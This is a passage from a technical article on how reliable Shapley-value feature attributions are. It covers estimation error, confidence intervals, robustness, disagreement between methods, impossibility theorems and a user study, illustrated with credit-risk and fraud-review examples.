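When an experiment will follow, the consequences of each kind of mistake matter more than the method's label. If the ranking spreads credit over a group of correlated genes, a laboratory that tests the highest-ranked genes will lose some time on several that do nothing. If the ranking gives all the credit to the wrong gene in the group, the laboratory may never test the one that is the cause.

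## How reliable is the explanation of a single prediction?

Even an approach that fits the question can give inaccurate credits, because the software usually only estimates them. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that income added 9 points to the predicted risk of default. That figure can be wrong for several reasons, and more computing time helps with only some of them.

### Sources of error

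The value function may measure something other than what the applicant asked about. In the earlier example with f = 2x₁ and a correlation of 0.8, x₁ gets a credit of 2 under the marginal approach and 1.2 under the conditional approach, and more data or computation would not remove this difference.

The conditional approach also needs an estimate of how the missing features depend on the known ones. More data reduces the error in this estimate, except for the part that comes from a wrong assumption, such as treating skewed incomes as normally distributed.

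With many features, the software can try only a sample of the possible sets of known features, or of the orders in which features become known. In the earlier lending example, income adds 6 points if it becomes known first and 12 if it becomes known second. An algorithm that draws orders at random averages the 6s and 12s it gets. The result is typically off by 0.3 points after 100 draws and by 0.03 after 10,000.

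The background sample may be too small or contain the wrong people. For f = 2x₁, where x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, the marginal credit is typically off by 0.2 with 100 background cases and by 0.02 with 10,000. But if an applicant wants a comparison with accepted applicants, a sample of all applicants gives the wrong comparison, however large it is.

| Source of error | Effect of more computation | Effect of more data |
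|---|---|---|
| Value function for another question | None | None |
| Poor estimate of the conditional distribution | Little | Smaller error, apart from wrong assumptions |
| Too few sets or orders sampled | Smaller error | None |
| Background sample too small | Smaller error, until it includes all the data | Smaller error |
| Background sample of the wrong people | None | None |

A common check is to run the software twice and compare the credit each feature receives. If both runs use the same 100 background cases, the comparison detects only the error from sampling feature sets or orders. Both runs share every other error, so their results can agree closely and still be wrong.

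### Confidence intervals for a population

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The share of samples in which it actually does is its coverage. Two papers from 2026 derive such intervals for Shapley values, but only for summaries over a population, not for the explanation of one person's prediction.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, published in February by Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, covers the average absolute and average squared marginal credit of a feature. Errors in the trained model bias a simple average of everyone's credits, and the usual formula for an interval ignores this bias. The paper adds terms, calculated partly from the real outcomes, that cancel most of it.

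These intervals describe the best possible prediction of the outcome from the features, not the model a bank uses. They also require that spliced inputs can occur in the population and aren't too rare. The paper calls the second condition mild, but for two jointly normal features it holds only if the correlation is below 0.5. The theory therefore doesn't cover the example with a correlation of 0.8, though the intervals might still work there.

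In September, Gnasso derived intervals for a conditional measure of global importance, which divides the variance of the model's output among the features according to how much each one helps to predict it. In one simulation, the model is 2x₁ + x₃, and the unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The conditional measure gives an importance of 2.72 for x₁ and 1.28 for x₂, while the marginal version gives 4 and 0.

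With 500 data points and five independent features, the coverage of Gnasso's 95 per cent intervals was between 0.91 and 0.96. That is close to the target, but the conditional approach is unnecessary when features are independent, because it agrees with the marginal one. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for them fell to 0.73 and 0.68. In a separate test at the same correlation, coverage for one of the two features fell as the sample grew, from 0.76 with 500 points to 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.46 with 2,000. The intervals became narrower, but the estimates stayed almost as spread out.

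Gnasso recommends treating features as one group if their correlation is about 0.9 or higher, or estimating the spread by resampling the data. But coverage was already low in the simulation with a correlation of 0.8, at 0.77 for x₁ and 0.70 for x₂.

The intervals also assume a form for the dependence between features. When Gnasso fitted a Gaussian copula to two features that were most strongly linked at low values, coverage fell to 0.80 and 0.88. The bound on the error from a wrong copula, mentioned earlier, is

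$$|\text{error}| \le 4M(2M+L)\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

M is the largest absolute output of the model, L is an upper limit on how fast the value function changes with the distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true copula and the closest copula of the assumed type. For a model that outputs a probability, M and L can both be 1. If a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8 links two features and the analyst treats them as independent, KL is 0.51 and the bound is about 12. But no feature's importance can exceed the variance of the output, which is at most 0.25 for a probability. The bound proves that the error vanishes as the assumed copula approaches the true one, but it is far too loose to show that the error in a given study is small.

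Merrick and Taly showed that, under a fixed model, the spread of the comparisons with individual background cases gives an interval for one person's marginal credit. This interval covers only the error from the size of the background sample. Whitehouse and colleagues mention a method for a single case's credit under the best possible prediction, but its error shrinks more slowly than usual as the data grow, and it requires credits that vary smoothly between cases.

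### Small changes in the applicant or the model

People expect two nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical explanations. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows when this is guaranteed. It assumes that the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If missing features are filled in with fixed reference values or marginal draws, v(S) also changes by at most L times that distance. A Shapley value averages differences between two values of v, so it can change by at most 2L times the distance.

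The conditional approach has a weaker guarantee, because changing the known features also changes the distribution of the missing ones. The limit for v(S) rises from L to L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M measures how fast the conditional distribution changes. For two standard normal features, M is about 1.05 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 5 at 0.99.

Suppose a model uses only income, and incomes drop sharply at a retirement age of 67. The conditional credit for age then differs greatly between a 66-year-old and a 67-year-old with the same income, although the model ignores age. The marginal credit for age is zero for both. Many smooth distributions come nowhere near the limit, so a large M is a warning rather than evidence of instability.

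The assumption about L holds for most neural networks but not for decision trees, whose output jumps at each split. These guarantees therefore don't apply to the many credit models built from trees. For neural networks, Lin and colleagues found that training a model so its output changes more slowly with its input made its explanations more robust.

They also compare explanations of the same case by two similar models. Under the conditional approach, the two models' values of v(S) can't differ by more than the largest difference between the models on real inputs. This holds for every case, whereas the guarantee from Miroshnikov and colleagues was an average over the population. With marginal draws, the limit is looser. Suppose two models that output probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, and 30 per cent of the spliced inputs are unrealistic. The two values of v(S) could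 then differ by as much as 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.307.

*The Attribution Impossibility* also gives a proof, checked by computer in the Lean language, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because retraining can swap two such features. A ranking that matches each model changes when the bank switches models, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about one of the models or incomplete because it leaves the two features tied. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore report a tie between such features instead of a single top reason.

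### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how closely six methods' explanations of the same prediction agree. Two methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, are black-box, and the other four use gradients. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so it is 0.6 if they share three of their top five. Another, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

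For a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features than on the defendant data, which had seven. For a news article classifier, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when both assigned importance to the same patches. Two gradient methods that assigned importance to individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

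Sampling error probably explains little of this, because Krishna and colleagues either ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities. In the earlier linear model, each additional thousand euros of income lowers the risk by 0.2 points. For an applicant who earns 10,000 euros less than average, the gradient for income is −0.2 and the SHAP credit is +2, so the two values have opposite signs even though both are correct.

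Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest checks before treating a disagreement between methods as real. The methods should explain the same output, use the same features, and share a value function and a reference. The analyst should then measure each method's approximation error. By that standard, most of the comparisons by Krishna and colleagues mix several differences between methods.

Some disagreement remains even when only the removal rule changes. The 2026 comparison by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the same algorithm, models and data for every kind of Shapley value, but rankings based on a reference value of zero didn't match those based on values drawn from the data.

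People who use these methods have no settled way to choose between explanations that conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always use several methods for the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a separate survey, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, they either gave an arbitrary reason, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

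### What an exact credit can't reveal

A refused applicant may want to know whether earning slightly more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of methods can't reliably answer such questions, even when computed perfectly.

The theorem covers methods that are linear and satisfy completeness, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

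Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from income alone, and the background sample has two people, who earn 20,000 and 60,000 euros. The model gives both a risk of 10 per cent, and it gives an applicant who earns 40,000 a risk of 12 per cent. Completeness requires the credit for income to be +2 percentage points, the output minus the background average. But the model's curve could pass through these three values in many ways. Near 40,000, the risk could rise by a percentage point for each additional thousand euros, or it could fall by one. The credit is +2 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the predicted risk.

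The theorem requires the background to include values outside the range the user is asking about, as it does here. It also requires the model to come from a class flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes neural networks of moderate size. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because they can then find the slope by dividing the credit by the distance from the mean.

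Under these conditions, suppose a user must decide from the credit alone which of two local behaviours a model has, for example rising or falling. Any decision rule has a guaranteed success rate for each behaviour, which is its success rate on the least favourable model of that kind. The two guaranteed rates can't add up to more than 1, and a coin toss achieves the same. (Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that methods must disagree with each other, which isn't what it proves.)

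This is a worst case, and explanations of trained models might be more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on five tables and three sets of images. They used the sign and size of a feature's credit to predict whether the output would rise when the feature rose, and the size alone to predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

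The way the test uses the credits explains part of this failure. Even in a linear model, a feature that raises the output gets a negative credit whenever its value is below average, so the sign alone gives the wrong direction about half the time. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when its reference was the lowest values in the data, since no feature is then below its reference. Still, people do use credits this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

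Their remedy is to query the model directly. In the experiments, 20 queries were enough to get the correct answer for a feature, with that feature moved up or down by as much as a tenth of its range. That makes 200 queries for a model with ten features. Each SHAP explanation on the tabular data used 50,000, because it combined 500 sets of features with 100 background cases. Guarantees take more queries when several features can change together. For a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90 per cent probability, whether changing ten features by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent.

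### Do explanations improve decisions?

An imperfect explanation could still help someone who reviews a model's decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with 37 reviewers, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts. For each case, a reviewer saw the case's data and the model's risk score. Except in some cases that had no explanation, the reviewer also saw a chart of the four largest credits with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The kind of Shapley value varied at random. The reviewer then judged whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of any explanation.

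The table shows odds ratios from the 3,735 reviews. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| What replaces missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform draws | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Joint draws (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
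| Independent draws | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional draws | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Similar cases that get a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically reliable, but a moderate benefit is still possible. For independent draws, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy is about 0.8 to 1.7. Reviewers' accuracy depended far more on how wrong the model's score was.

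Reviewers reported higher confidence with conditional explanations, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead people to rely too much on a model. The researchers also found that common automatic scores, such as how fast the prediction changes when the top features are removed, didn't predict which explanations people found clear. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence.

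One weakness of the comparison between kinds of Shapley value is that a neural network predicted the credits instead of calculating them, so that explanations would take only milliseconds. The network's top feature matched KernelSHAP's in 80 per cent of cases for joint draws but only 63 per cent for conditional draws. Reviewers of conditional explanations therefore often saw the wrong top feature, and exact credits might have affected them differently.

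### What a report should state

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for any study that reports feature credits. The table shows the checklist with their illustrative example, a credit model made of boosted trees.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Boosted trees; one applicant's probability of default |
| What counts as a feature | The 14 columns of the table |
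| Reference or background sample | 1,000 training cases |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Algorithm and sampling | Marginal TreeSHAP, all sets included |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity and others |
| Approximation error and randomness | Exact, no sampling error |
| Sanity check | Credits change when the model's parameters are randomised |
| Faithfulness or stability | Average squared error of 0.012 when the credits predict the effect of small random changes |
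| Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The list would settle many of the ambiguities described above, such as which version of TreeSHAP a study used. But the example leaves out the sampling error described above. TreeSHAP is exact for a given background sample, but a different sample of 1,000 cases would give slightly different credits. If the comparisons with individual background cases have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a credit is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points.

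An auditor who can only query the model also cannot run the sanity check, because its two accepted forms are randomising the model's parameters and retraining it on shuffled outcomes. The auditor could instead change the features with the largest credits and report how the output changes.

A study that uses the conditional approach should also name its estimator and report the estimator's error on cases it wasn't trained on, so that readers can judge the credits. Every study should state the question its credits are meant to answer, which none of the ten items covers. A bank could then tell the refused applicant: "Compared with 1,000 accepted applicants, your income raised the predicted risk by 9 points, give or take 0.6. This doesn't tell you how the risk would change if you earned more."
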